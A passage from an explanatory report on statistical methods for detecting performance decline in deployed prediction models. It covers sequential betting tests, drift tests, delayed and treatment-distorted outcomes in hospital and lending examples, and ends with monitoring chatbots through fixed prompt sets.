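For the hospital, let z_t be 1 if a deteriorating patient had no alert and 0 otherwise, and let ε be the miss rate at launch, 0.36. With a constant bet of 0.5, each missed patient multiplies the money by 1.32 and each caught patient multiplies it by 0.82. If the model still misses 36 per cent of deteriorating patients, the average multiplier is 0.36 × 1.32 + 0.64 × 0.82 = 1, so the bet is fair. If sensitivity falls to 44 per cent, the money typically grows by 7 per cent per deteriorating patient and reaches 20 after about 44 of them, in under two weeks.

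The same bet fails for a small decline. If sensitivity falls only to 59 per cent, a gambler who always bets 0.5 risks too much and tends to lose money, even though the odds are favourable. With a bet of about 0.22, the gambler's money would reach 20 after roughly 560 events. Since nobody knows the size of a decline beforehand, Timans and colleagues adjust the bet as data arrive, raising it when the average error is well above ε and varies little.

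The method was tested on a classifier that had to recognise images unlike its training data, on satellite photographs spanning 16 years, and on records of a ship's turbine as it wore down. Each test permitted an error rate of 10 per cent and a 10 per cent chance of a false alarm. In the first test, tracking the average error and raising an alarm when it passed the limit followed the true error closely but gave too many false alarms. The betting methods kept to their false-alarm limit but took longer to detect real violations.

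### Alarms for harmful changes only

Many changes in the data do no harm. A model that separates two diseases well may go on doing so when one of them becomes more common. Podkopaev and Ramdas argue that a monitor should ignore such changes, and they build a sequential test that measures harm directly. From the baseline sample they compute an upper bound U₀ on the model's original error. From the cases in use they compute L_t, the lower end of a confidence sequence for its error since release. The alarm comes when:

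L_t > U₀ + ε_tol

Here ε_tol is the tolerated increase, like Dolin and colleagues' τ. If each bound has at most a 2.5 per cent chance of being wrong, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5 per cent. The method requires errors to have a maximum size and cases to be independent, but the distribution of cases may keep changing.

In one experiment, researchers trained a small neural network on clean handwritten digits and then gave it distorted ones. They tested for a 10-point rise in the error rate, 50 times for each distortion. Clean digits caused no alarm. Only shifting the digit within the image was consistently harmful, although a human reader would arguably find it the mildest distortion, so guessing the harm by eye would have picked out the wrong one. In another experiment, which added artificial fog to photographs, only the heaviest of three fog levels consistently reduced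 performance by more than the tolerated five points. A monitor that looked for any change in the images could have raised an alarm for every distortion and fog level, including those that were not consistently harmful.

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, timed this test on a small language model answering questions, with one scored answer per step. From step 200 they gave the model questions it could not answer correctly. Its error passed the tolerated level at about step 280, and the test raised the alarm at about step 530. A version that adds answers scored by another model raised it about 30 steps sooner. Their usual setting allowed a 25 per cent chance of a false alarm, so an operator who tolerated less risk of one would have waited longer.

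The first 80 steps of that delay occurred because the test tracks the average error since release, and the good early answers offset the later bad ones. This can be a serious flaw when a model has a long good record. Suppose the hospital tolerates a five-point fall in sensitivity, and its model works well for two years and then loses ten points. The average since release will take another two years to cross the limit.

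Podkopaev and Ramdas describe a way round this, which is to start a new test at every case and raise an alarm when any of the tests does. This weakens the guarantee to an average of at least 1/δ cases before a false alarm, where δ is the error level of each test. When δ is 5 per cent, the guaranteed average is only 20 cases, so the operator needs a much smaller δ. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) applies a related method to harmful changes and shows that smaller rises in the model's loss again take longer to detect on average.

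### Conformal martingales and WATCH

A *conformal martingale* also uses betting, but tests the hypothesis that the data have not changed at all. For each new case, the operator computes the share of cases so far whose errors were at least as large as the new one's. If nothing has changed, this share, called the conformal p-value, is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If bets on low values make money, that is evidence that errors are growing.

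Podkopaev and Ramdas found two faults in this approach. The martingale did not grow when a harmful change was present from the first case, because there were no earlier good cases for comparison. When the change was gradual, harmless and harmful drifts produced similar curves.

Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, try to remove the unnecessary alarms by giving more weight to earlier cases that resemble the current ones. If a hospital starts to receive younger patients, their method compares the system's errors on those patients mainly with its errors on earlier young patients, so the change in mix alone does not look like a decline. In a test on US medical spending data, they made a harmless change to the mix after the 500th of 3,000 cases. The ordinary conformal martingale raised alarms, but WATCH did not. WATCH also runs a second martingale on the inputs alone. If only the main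 martingale raises an alarm, the likely cause is concept drift, which usually calls for a different repair from a change in the mix of patients.

Prinster and colleagues then compared how quickly the methods detected a harmful concept drift in three datasets, averaging over 200 runs. The entries show the number of cases between the change and the alarm. In the first two columns of figures, each method had at most a 1 per cent chance of ever raising a false alarm. In the last two, the expected time to a false alarm was 20,000 cases for each method.

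| Dataset | WATCH, 1% limit | Podkopaev and Ramdas, 1% limit | WATCH, 20,000 cases | Podkopaev and Ramdas, 20,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 537 | 102 | 111 |
| Bicycle hire | 190 | 603 | 156 | 154 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 803 | 143 | 193 |

Under the stricter guarantee, WATCH was more than three times as fast as Podkopaev and Ramdas's restarted test. The weighting contributed little to this, since ordinary conformal martingales were just as fast. Under the looser guarantee, WATCH's advantage was small for medical spending and absent for bicycle hire, although the restarted test takes far more computation. WATCH detects a change that it cannot account for by the mix of cases, whether or not the change exceeds any tolerance, while the restarted test detects a rise in error. A hospital that has set a limit as a number of patients can translate it directly into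 ε_tol, but not into a setting of WATCH.

The theory behind WATCH also needed correcting. Early versions of the paper left out an assumption about how new cases may depend on earlier ones, and the main theorem is false without it. Prinster and colleagues added the assumption and report that it holds in the setting they tested, so their experimental results stand.

Conformal martingales have a further weakness, which is that new cases join the pool for later comparisons. After a decline, bad cases gradually fill the pool, and further bad cases start to look normal. Keeping the comparison sample fixed avoids this, but comparing every new case with the same sample makes the results depend on one another. Kuang and Xia (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales*, worked out the exact form of that dependence. Suppose the fixed sample has n cases, and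 let the rank of a new case be its position among them. If nothing has changed, the probability that case t has rank j is:

(1 + number of earlier new cases with rank j) / (n + t)

The gambler can bet against these probabilities without inflating the false-alarm rate. With heavily corrupted photographs and only 20 clean ones for comparison, Kuang and Xia's method detected 80 per cent of the changes within 28 images. An ordinary conformal martingale needed 176 images, and an earlier method with a fixed sample had not reached 80 per cent after 5,000. With 50 clean photographs, the three methods needed 20, 40 and 94 images respectively. These experiments used the classifier's uncertainty about each image, not its errors. An operator that knows the outcomes could use prediction errors instead, though the detection delays might be quite different.

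Kuang and Xia also prove that a small comparison sample limits the chance of detecting a shift for every method that makes no assumptions about the distribution. With 20 comparison cases and a 5 per cent false-alarm limit, their formula gives at most a 72 per cent chance of detecting a shift of half a standard deviation in normally distributed data, even if monitoring never ends. The hospital had the same problem with its baseline of 100 events.

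### Declines that come late

Most systems work normally for some time before anything goes wrong, and a betting monitor can lose money throughout that time. In the hospital example, the constant bet of 0.5 breaks even on average, but only because of rare lucky runs. A typical gambler loses about 2.7 per cent per event and has almost nothing left after a year without decline. If sensitivity then falls to 44 per cent, the alarm takes about 520 events instead of 44, or more than five months instead of two weeks. Adjusting the bets reduces the loss but does not remove it, and Timans and colleagues' estimate of the worst-case delay also grows with the time before the change. They shorten the delay by considering only recent cases, but this raises the risk of false alarms.

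Liu and colleagues' method divides the initial money among many imaginary gamblers who start betting at different times. A gambler who starts just after the decline had no chance to lose money while the model was working well. On simulated data, the median delay of an earlier betting method rose from 24 to 216 cases when 4,000 normal cases preceded the change. With the new method, the delay grew by two to four cases each time the normal period became 2.7 times as long. When corrupted photographs followed 8,000 clean ones, the new method needed 51 images to detect the change and the earlier method needed 245. The new method kept its false-alarm rate below the 5 per cent target throughout, while an ordinary conformal martingale reached 10 per cent in one setting. Like Kuang and Xia, Liu and colleagues monitored the classifier's uncertainty.

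Liu and colleagues prove that if a method limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm, its detection delay must grow at least with the logarithm of the time before the change. CUSUM avoids this only because it will eventually raise a false alarm. CUSUM probably still suits the hospital, which is likely to replace the model within a few years. Over four years, a CUSUM with h = 5 has about the same 5 per cent chance of a false alarm as a betting monitor has over all time. The betting monitor is the better choice where a false alarm has serious consequences, such as shutting a system down automatically, or where the distribution of the data is unknown.

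### Many monitors at once

A hospital that tracks five measures in four patient groups has 20 monitors. If each monitor has a 5 per cent chance of ever raising a false alarm, and the monitors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64 per cent. Timans and colleagues note that their guarantee covers each monitor over time, not a set of monitors together.

Dividing the 5 per cent by 20 restores the overall guarantee. With a betting monitor, the gambler then has to reach 400 instead of 20, but this takes only twice as long because the money grows by multiplication. The hospital would detect the fall in sensitivity to 44 per cent after about 88 events instead of 44.

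The alternative is to limit the share of alarms that are false, rather than the chance of any false alarm. Dolin and colleagues point to two procedures that do this: SAFFRON, which distributes an error budget over tests as they arrive, and e-BH, which works with betting monitors. Under e-BH with 20 monitors and a 5 per cent limit, a single monitor must still reach 400 to raise an alarm by itself, but if five monitors have all reached 80, all five raise alarms. This suits a hospital because a real fault, such as a broken laboratory feed, usually affects several measures at once.

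### Failures that an average hides

In the previous section, the failure among patients who speak little English barely changed the overall figure. It may not change it at all if the system improves for other patients. Suppose sensitivity drops from 64 to 34 per cent for this tenth of the patients and rises to 67 per cent for everyone else. The hospital still catches 64 of 100 deteriorating patients a month, so no monitor of the average will raise an alarm, whatever its statistical guarantee.

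Dolin and colleagues propose a test for such cases. The analyst marks each prediction as correct or incorrect and tests whether the joint distribution of patient characteristics and correctness differs from the baseline. In the example it does, because errors now concentrate in one group. The test can also raise an alarm when only the mix of patients has changed, which may be harmless, and it loses power as the number of characteristics grows.

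An alarm from this test doesn't identify the group. Dolin and colleagues suggest searching for the group G whose performance has fallen most, subject to a minimum size r:

maximise M₀(G) − M₁(G), with |G| ≥ r

They list this as an open problem. It is hard because the hospital's monthly estimates for groups with ten events are very uncertain. A search through a hundred such groups will almost certainly find one where the model's performance seems to have collapsed, even if the model is working as well as ever. The hospital should treat this result as a suspicion and test that one group again on patients who come in afterwards.

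## Detecting decline when outcomes are late, missing or changed by the system

The methods in the previous section need a true outcome for every prediction soon after the system makes it, which many organisations don't have. A bank that counts a loan as bad if the borrower defaults within two years won't know all the outcomes for loans it made in January 2026 until January 2028. If the link between income and default changed that first month, the bank would lend on a faulty model for two years before it had complete outcomes for those loans.

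Some outcomes are never observed. A skin clinic takes biopsies from the patients its model flags and sends most of the others home, so nobody learns which of the patients sent home had cancer. A bank never finds out whether an applicant it rejected would have repaid the loan.

A system can also change the outcome it predicts. If a nurse responds to an alert and treats the patient, the patient doesn't deteriorate, and the alert looks false in the records. Fybish and Susnjak (2026), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, call this dynamic self-negating. They contrast it with self-fulfilling predictions. A bank that charges a risky applicant more interest may cause the default it expected, and doctors who withdraw treatment because a model predicts death may cause that death. Unless monitoring corrects for these effects, it makes a self-negating model look worse than it is and a self-fulfilling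 one look better.

### Tests on inputs and outputs

Inputs and predictions are available at once, so the usual fallback is to compare their current distribution with the baseline. Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, describes the population stability index (PSI) as the most common monitoring metric in financial services. The analyst sorts cases into bands, with a share b_k in band k at baseline and a share a_k now, and computes:

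PSI = Σ (a_k − b_k) × ln(a_k / b_k)

Suppose the hospital from the earlier sections sorts its 1,000 monthly patients by predicted risk, and that sicker patients arrive in winter.

| Predicted risk | Patients at launch | Patients in winter | Contribution to PSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | 500 | 300 | 0.102 |
| 5–15% | 250 | 250 | 0 |
| 15–30% | 150 | 250 | 0.051 |
| Above 30% | 100 | 200 | 0.069 |
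| Total | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.22 |

A common rule of thumb is that a PSI above 0.2 is a significant shift. Solozobov points out that this rule has no known error rate. It also doesn't account for the number of cases. With four bands and 1,000 patients in each period, chance alone produces a PSI of about 0.006, so the hospital could confidently detect many changes with a PSI well below 0.2.

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test does take sample size into account. Its statistic is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. At launch, 50 per cent of patients had a predicted risk below 5 per cent, compared with 30 per cent in winter, so the gap is at least 20 percentage points. With 1,000 patients in each period, a gap of about 6 points is significant at the 5 per cent level. With 100,000 in each, a gap of about 0.6 points is significant, so a large operator would get alarms about changes too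 small to matter.

This test handles one variable at a time. Fast heart rates and low blood pressures may each be as common as before but now occur in the same patients, and separate tests would miss that. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares whole records. The analyst chooses a function k, called a kernel, that scores how similar two records are, and computes:

MMD² = average k(old, old) + average k(new, new) − 2 × average k(old, new)

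If nothing has changed, an old record and a new one are on average as similar as two records from the same period, so the result is close to zero. The choice of kernel matters. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* warns that tests can lose power when records have many variables. It recommends the Anderson-Darling test over the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test where rare events matter, such as a small rise in the number of extremely sick patients.

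*Failing Loudly* (2019), by Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, is an influential early comparison of detection methods that applied artificial changes to image datasets. Running the images through a trained classifier and testing its outputs instead of the raw pixels worked best. In a 2024 benchmark by Lukats and colleagues, cited by Solozobov, no detector was best for all types and speeds of drift across over 2,700 experimental configurations.

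None of these tests identifies the cause of a change. *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2025) describes a shop whose model predicts which customers will leave. Page visits by younger users suddenly drop, and the drift monitor raises an alarm. If the shop ran a campaign aimed at older customers, it can wait. If a competitor's sale changed how young customers behave, the model needs retraining. If someone changed a data format, an engineer has to repair the feed. The alarm is the same in all three cases, so the engineer has to check marketing calendars and error logs to find the cause.

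### Drift without harm, and harm without drift

The model may be working well in the hospital's winter month. Suppose the average predicted risks in the four bands are 2, 10, 20 and 35 per cent, and patients in each band still deteriorate at those rates. The model then predicts 151 deteriorations and the hospital has 151, so the change that set off the PSI alarm did not make the predictions worse.

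Now suppose that the mix of patients is the same as at launch, but a new infection affects patients whom the model rates as low risk. In the lowest band, 6 per cent deteriorate instead of 2 per cent. That adds 20 deteriorations a month, none of which triggers an alert.

| | Launch | Winter | New infection |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSI against launch | 0 | 0.22 | 0 |
| Predicted deteriorations | 100 | 151 | 100 |
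| Actual deteriorations | 100 | 151 | 120 |
| Sensitivity | 64% | 78% | 53% |

The infection lowers sensitivity by 11 points, but all the inputs and outputs look the same as they did at launch. A more sophisticated drift test would not detect the decline, because the data it uses has not drifted.

Solozobov produced a similar pattern with a simple fraud model and 590,540 online transactions. Solozobov first added noise to three inputs. The input-drift signal reached its maximum in the first month, but the model's F1 score, which combines the share of frauds caught with the share of flags that are correct, was 0.179, compared with 0.178 without the noise. Heavier noise in later months lowered F1 somewhat. Solozobov then left the inputs unchanged and relabelled a growing share of frauds as legitimate. By the fifth month, F1 had fallen to 0.008, but every drift signal was the same as without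 the relabelling.

The winter month would still do some harm, because nurses would receive about 440 alerts instead of 244. Output monitoring is good at catching this kind of problem because alerts can be counted without knowing outcomes. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* (Amusa, Okunola and colleagues, 2026) mentions a sepsis model whose alerts rose by 43 per cent during the covid-19 pandemic, and which its operators temporarily switched off.

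### What an assumption buys

An operator can learn more from unlabelled data by assuming something about the change. *Towards Practicable Sequential Shift Detectors* (2023) argues this against the common view that unlabelled data can reveal only covariate shift, a change in the mix of cases. *Sequential changepoint detection in classification data under label shift* (2020) develops a detector that assumes label shift, a change only in how common the outcome is.

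The hospital can use this assumption with simple arithmetic. Its model sends alerts for 64 per cent of patients who will deteriorate and 20 per cent of those who won't. If π is the share who will deteriorate, then:

share with an alert = 0.64π + 0.20(1 − π)

At launch, π was 10 per cent and 24.4 per cent of patients had alerts. If 28.8 per cent have alerts one month, the hospital can estimate that π has doubled to 20 per cent before any outcomes arrive. Sampling error in one month's data gives this estimate a range of about 14 to 26 per cent. The estimate would also be wrong if the extra alerts came from a change in the mix of patients, like the one in winter. The hospital cannot tell these two explanations apart from the alert count alone, so it needs some other reason, such as a known epidemic, to prefer one.

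### Estimates from the model's own confidence

Several methods estimate accuracy itself. Confidence-based performance estimation treats the model's probabilities as correct and calculates the performance they imply. At launch, the hospital's predicted risks add up to 100 across all patients and 64 across patients with alerts, so estimated sensitivity is 64 per cent. In the winter month the same calculation gives 78 per cent, which is correct. In the month of the infection it gives 64 per cent again, but the true figure is 53 per cent.

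The method requires the model to be calibrated on the new cases, but a change in the relationship between cases and outcomes destroys that calibration. Solozobov calls this circular, since the estimates are least reliable when the operator most needs them, and notes that they are typically too optimistic.

*Average thresholded confidence*, from *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) by Garg and colleagues, doesn't need calibrated probabilities. Suppose a classifier is right on 90 per cent of labelled test cases. The analyst finds the confidence level t that 10 per cent of those cases fall below, say 0.7. If 18 per cent of new cases fall below 0.7, the estimated accuracy is 82 per cent:

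estimated accuracy = share of new cases with confidence of at least t

This method assumes that the share of cases below t continues to match the share of errors. That assumption would fail if the classifier became confidently wrong. Garg and colleagues also argue that no method can estimate accuracy on new data without some assumption about how the data have changed. The hospital's infection shows why, because the same unlabelled records are compatible with a sensitivity of 64 or 53 per cent.

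### Predicting where the errors are

In *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024) train a second model to predict the first model's errors. Predicting errors can be easier than the original task. If a credit model is unreliable for applicants with short credit histories, the second model only has to recognise short histories.

They build on Podkopaev and Ramdas's sequential test, which raises an alarm when a model's average error has risen by more than a tolerated amount. Substituting predicted errors for true ones works poorly, because the predictions are imprecise. Amoukou and colleagues therefore use the second model only to separate cases with high errors from cases with low ones:

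1. On labelled baseline data, they choose a cut-off for the predicted error, so that as many high-error cases as possible lie above it while at most 20 per cent of the cases above it are there wrongly.
2. In production, they track the share of cases above the cut-off and subtract the share that was wrongly above it at baseline.
3. They raise an alarm when a lower confidence bound on the result exceeds an upper bound on the baseline share of correctly flagged cases, plus a tolerance.

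The limit on false alarms holds if wrongly flagged cases are no more common in production than at baseline. Nobody can check this without outcomes, though Amoukou and colleagues found only small violations in their experiments.

In one of these experiments, they removed part of the population from four tabular datasets, trained models on what remained, and then gradually put the missing part back. The error predictors were weak, explaining between 10 and 26 per cent of the variation in errors. Even so, the test detected 83 per cent of harmful shifts, and 11 per cent of its alarms were false. When the predicted errors were used in the original test, it detected 67 per cent of harmful shifts, and 41 per cent of its alarms were false. The two sets of figures aren't quite comparable, because each method was measured against its own list of harmful shifts, those it detected when given the true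 errors.

Amoukou and colleagues' method did less well on natural changes. For each US state, they trained a model on 2014 census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, then tested it on other states and later years. Their method detected 48 per cent of the harmful shifts, on average about 430 cases after the change, and only 2 per cent of its alarms were false. The plug-in version detected 1 per cent of the harmful shifts. An operator can therefore take an alarm from this monitor seriously, but months without an alarm are weak evidence that the model is sound. Because the second model also uses only inputs, it could not have detected the hospital's infection.

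### Labelling a chosen sample

The direct remedy for missing outcomes is to find them for some of the cases, but the result depends heavily on which cases are chosen. Suppose the skin clinic sees 1,000 patients, 50 of whom have cancer, and its model flags 40 of those along with 95 healthy patients. The clinic takes biopsies from everyone flagged and from a random tenth of the other 865, where it finds one more cancer. Counting only confirmed cases, the model caught 40 of 41 cancers, or 98 per cent, but its true sensitivity is 40 of 50, or 80 per cent. Statisticians call this distortion *verification bias*.

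Because the clinic chose at random which tenth of unflagged patients to biopsy, it can correct the sensitivity estimate. Each biopsied patient in that group represents ten, so the one cancer found counts as ten, and estimated sensitivity is 40 / (40 + 10) = 80 per cent. If doctors had instead picked the patients who worried them, the clinic would not know how much weight to give each one.

The corrected figure is unbiased but imprecise. A random tenth could easily have contained no cancers or three, which would have made the estimate 100 or 57 per cent. The clinic can improve the estimate by sampling more heavily among patients just below the model's cut-off, where missed cancers are probably more common, as long as it records each patient's chance of selection and weights the results accordingly. It could also ask a second dermatologist to examine the photographs. This would spare healthy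 people a biopsy, but the clinic would be checking the model against an opinion rather than the true outcome.

### Proxy outcomes

A bank can estimate how many of its loans will default within two years from the number that default in the first six months. Suppose that of every 10,000 past loans, 300 defaulted within two years, 120 of them in the first six months. If 150 of the latest 10,000 default in their first six months, the bank can project 150 × 300/120 = 375 defaults within two years. Unlike a drift test, this method can reveal a change in how borrowers with a given history behave.

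The projection assumes that defaults arrive at the same pace as before. If the bank grants struggling borrowers a six-month payment holiday, early defaults fall and the model seems to have improved, but the same borrowers default later. Early outcomes can also be unrepresentative. Customers report some kinds of card fraud within days and never notice others, so a model that has become worse at catching the kinds they miss may still look good.

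Other proxies are less directly related to the outcome. Solozobov lists complaints, manual reviews and the rate at which staff override the system. All of these can rise when a model gets worse, but also because of a new policy or a staff shortage. Disagreement with a second model is another possible signal, but two models trained on the same outdated data can agree and both be wrong. Before relying on any proxy, an organisation should check it against past periods for which it has the real outcomes, and repeat the check as new outcomes come in.

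### Grading the evidence during the wait

Solozobov's proposal is to measure whether the available evidence is good enough to support a decision, instead of trying to detect every decline. The score, from 0 to 1, is:

S = A × (0.20C + 0.30F + 0.30R + 0.20P)

C is completeness, the share of decisions with known outcomes. F is freshness, which falls as the latest outcomes age. R is reliability, measured in the fraud experiment by the F1 score. P is representativeness, the similarity of current inputs to the reference data. The factor A lowers the whole score when completeness or reliability falls below a minimum, so that fresh data cannot make up for missing outcomes. A score of 0.8 or more counts as sufficient and a score below 0.5 as insufficient. These thresholds come with no guidance on what an organisation should do at each level.

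Until outcomes arrive, an operator has to estimate R and P from drift and confidence signals. Solozobov tested this on the fraud data over five monthly windows. When the inputs changed, with or without a change in the labels, the estimated score responded in all five windows. When only the labels changed, it responded in none. In the third month of the label-only scenario, the estimate was 0.57, above the minimum, while the score computed from true outcomes was 0.17.

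This early test covers one dataset, with artificial drift and three of the seven proposed kinds of proxy. The perfect detection rate is less impressive than it sounds because Solozobov counted a detection when the score differed from its value in an undisturbed copy of the same month, which a real operator doesn't have. Completeness and freshness make up half of the weight in the formula, and both fall with time whatever the model does. In a simulation without any drift, the score dropped below 0.5 after about 32 days, largely because of the assumed rate of decay and a weak reference model that started near the limit. Nobody has yet shown that organisations make better decisions with the score than with a simple rule such as "obtain fresh outcomes every month". The score is still useful for drawing attention to how old and how complete the evidence was when someone decided to keep the system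 running.

### When treatment hides the outcome

Outcomes that are recorded promptly and completely can still mislead if the system has changed them. Suppose the hospital's nurses were wary of the alerts at launch, but a year later they trust the alerts and prevent half of the deteriorations the model warns about. Of the 64 patients a month who would have deteriorated after an alert, 32 now do.

| | Launch | A year later |
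|---|---|---|
| Deteriorated after an alert | 64 | 32 |
| Deteriorated without an alert | 36 | 36 |
| Apparent sensitivity | 64% | 47% |
| Apparent positive predictive value | 26% | 13% |
| Observed / predicted deteriorations | 1.00 | 0.68 |

The model is as good as before and spares 32 patients a month, but its figures would cross any sensible limit. A manager who relied on them would withdraw the model because it was preventing harm. The size of the distortion depends on how often staff act on the alerts. Amusa and colleagues describe an early-warning score at two Duke University hospitals where nurses ignored 86 per cent of alerts, and transfers to intensive care and deaths did not measurably change. The outcomes there would be nearly undistorted, but only because the score had apparently done little to change them.

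An obvious remedy is to score the model only on untreated patients, whose outcomes nobody altered. These patients are mostly those with low predicted risks, so their overall error rate or AUC does not describe the whole population. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, show that the comparison can still be valid if the monitor looks at patients with the same predicted risk and tracks how many of them have the event. One of two conditions must also hold:

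- *Conditional exchangeability*: among patients with the same prediction (and the same values of any other recorded factors that the monitor takes into account), the treated would have fared like the untreated had nobody treated them.
- *Time-constant selection bias*: doctors may use information that nobody records, but the resulting difference between untreated patients and all patients stays the same over time.

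Suppose that 40 per cent of patients with a certain score would deteriorate without treatment, but only 30 per cent of the untreated ones do, because doctors spot and treat the sickest. If the figure among the untreated later rises to 40 per cent, and the doctors' selection has not changed, the risk without treatment for all patients with that score has also risen by ten points, because the bias cancels out of the comparison. It would not cancel if doctors had noticed that the model was failing and begun to rely more on their own judgement. In the worst case that Feng and colleagues simulated, doctors made this change just as the model declined, and the chance of detecting the decline fell by 30 per cent.

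They also simulated doctors who trusted the model, treating nearly everyone with a predicted risk above 50 per cent and almost nobody below it. When the decline was concentrated in high-risk patients, this trust delayed detection substantially because hardly any of those patients went untreated. When risks changed equally at both ends of the scale, trust had little effect on how quickly the decline was detected.

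Researchers used past records of 2,434 surgical patients to test the monitoring of a model that predicts nausea after an operation. They counted patients as treated if they had received at least two anti-nausea drugs. The monitor raised an alarm in late 2020 and dated the change to about May. The cause remained uncertain because the department had changed its drug practice, the pandemic had altered who had surgery, and the virus may have affected patients' health. The analysis assumed conditional exchangeability, meaning that treated and untreated patients with the same recorded characteristics would have had the same risk of nausea if they had been treated alike.

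### Weighting and randomising

Another remedy is to weight each untreated patient by one divided by the probability that such a patient goes untreated, much as the skin clinic did with its biopsies. If nurses treat 95 per cent of patients with alerts, about 12 of the hospital's 244 remain untreated each month, and each counts as 20 patients. The estimate then depends heavily on the outcomes of a few people, and if nurses treat everyone, there are no untreated patients to weight. The problem gets worse as a model becomes more accurate, because nurses follow its alerts more often.

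*Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) compares six procedures for monitoring a model that predicts readmission to hospital. Each procedure tracks average predictive values, predictive values in named subgroups, or overconfident predictions in any subgroup, using one of two sources of data. In one source, doctors choose who gets a follow-up appointment. In the other, appointments are assigned at random, with odds that favour the model's recommendation.

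In simulations by Feng and colleagues, a monitor that ignored treatment was the fastest to detect changes in some settings and among the slowest in others. Of the procedures that corrected for treatment, monitoring for overconfident predictions was consistently the most powerful, though an alarm may only mean that the model was badly calibrated from the start. Randomising patients sped up detection when the change affected those who received follow-up. It slowed detection when the change affected those who did not, because fewer patients went untreated under randomisation than when doctors decided, which left fewer cases to learn from. For this model, Feng and colleagues considered it reasonable to monitor overconfidence in ordinary data, without randomising anyone.

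### Withholding alerts from a random few

The most direct way to see what would have happened without the system is to compute its predictions for a random group of patients, called a *hold-out set*, without showing the predictions to anyone. *Holdouts set for safe predictive model updating* (2022) proposes this mainly to obtain retraining data that the system has not influenced, but the same data would also serve for monitoring.

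The objection to hold-out sets is that some patients lose a warning that could have helped them, for the benefit of others. The proposal concedes that hold-out sets appear "ethically tenuous" in medicine, but argues that there is often no viable alternative. Patients who received a score but no treatment are not an adequate substitute, and without good data the hospital cannot respond properly when conditions change, which also harms patients. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (2024) describes a choice between never updating a model, updating it on distorted data and updating it with a hold-out set, all of which have drawbacks. It argues that withholding scores must not create an unacceptable risk of harm and must respect autonomy and justice, and it calls for robust protocols and patient involvement.

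If the hospital withholds alerts from 5 per cent of patients, or 50 a month, about 5 of them will deteriorate. About 3.2 of those would have had an alert, and nurses would have prevented half of these deteriorations, so the hold-out leads to about 1.6 preventable deteriorations a month. Detecting a ten-point fall in sensitivity requires about 150 deteriorations, as calculated earlier, which would take two and a half years at 5 a month. A hold-out of 20 per cent would shorten this to seven and a half months but lead to 6.4 preventable deteriorations a month. With either hold-out, about 48 preventable deteriorations would occur by the time the hospital had enough data to detect the fall.

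A ten-point fall causes about 5 preventable deteriorations a month, since the model misses 10 more patients and nurses would have saved half. The hold-out is therefore justified only if it reveals the decline at least ten months sooner than other methods would, and it does just as much harm in years when the model is working well. For this hospital, the argument that no alternative exists looks weak, because monitoring untreated patients at each level of risk does not withhold a warning from anyone. The case for a hold-out is stronger where staff act on nearly every alert, leaving almost no untreated patients, and where missing an alert, such as a reminder to book a routine appointment, does little harm.

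## Monitoring chatbots and agents in use

The hospital's risk model gives each patient a number, and within days the hospital can check it against whether the patient deteriorated. Chatbot answers can rarely be checked this way. Suppose the hospital also has a chatbot that answers patients' questions about medicines and appointments, in 20,000 conversations a month. If a patient asks what to do about a missed tablet, hundreds of differently worded answers would be fine and a few would be dangerous, and the hospital usually doesn't find out which kind the patient received. Someone therefore has to decide what counts as a good answer before the hospital can measure how well the chatbot performs.

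A chatbot can also give different answers to the same prompt. A language model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word) and normally uses those probabilities to draw one at random. A setting called the temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature zero the model should always choose the most probable token, but its answers can still vary because a server processes many users' requests together, which slightly alters the arithmetic.

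Nor does the hospital control the whole system. It sends each question over an API, a connection between programs, to a model that a vendor runs. Alenezi (2026), in *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems*, writes the configuration of such a system as a list of six parts:

c = (k, d, f, θ, p, e)

Here k is the code, d the data, f the definitions of the features computed from the data, θ the model's parameters, p the prompts and e the environment in which everything runs. Behaviour depends on all six, and the vendor can change several of them without changing the model's name.

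Small faults can add up over an agent's many steps. Suppose an agent books appointments in 20 steps, gets each step right 99 per cent of the time and fails if any step goes wrong. It completes 0.99²⁰, or 82 per cent, of its tasks. If its reliability slips to 98 per cent per step, which a test of single steps could easily miss, it completes only 67 per cent. Real agents often repair their own mistakes, so the loss would usually be smaller. But these repairs also hide faults, because an agent can make more errors while still completing the same share of tasks.

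### Re-running a fixed set of prompts

The simplest check is what Alenezi calls a "golden set", a fixed collection of test cases with a measure and a threshold for each quality that matters. The hospital's pharmacists could write several hundred questions, note what an acceptable answer to each must contain, and run the set every week. Because the questions stay the same, a lower score points to a change in the system and not in the patients. But detecting a small change, such as a fall from 80 to 77 per cent acceptable answers, takes about 1,140 independent answers at the error rates used earlier for the hospital's alerts.

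A well-known early attempt shows how such a test can mislead. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) put the same questions to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. One task in the first edition of the paper was to say whether each of 500 numbers was prime. As Scientific American reported, the share of correct answers fell from 97.6 to 2.4 per cent, and many people concluded that GPT-4 had become worse.

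All 500 numbers in the test were prime. In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) repeated the test with 500 composite numbers and found that the March version almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite". Always guessing "prime" earns full marks on a test of primes, so the score collapsed because the model's guessing habit had changed. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish a model's capability, which it acquires in its long initial training, from its behaviour, which developers regularly alter by fine-tuning. They raised a similar objection to the programming test, which counted a reply as a failure if the code would not run exactly as given. The June version had begun to add explanatory text around its code.

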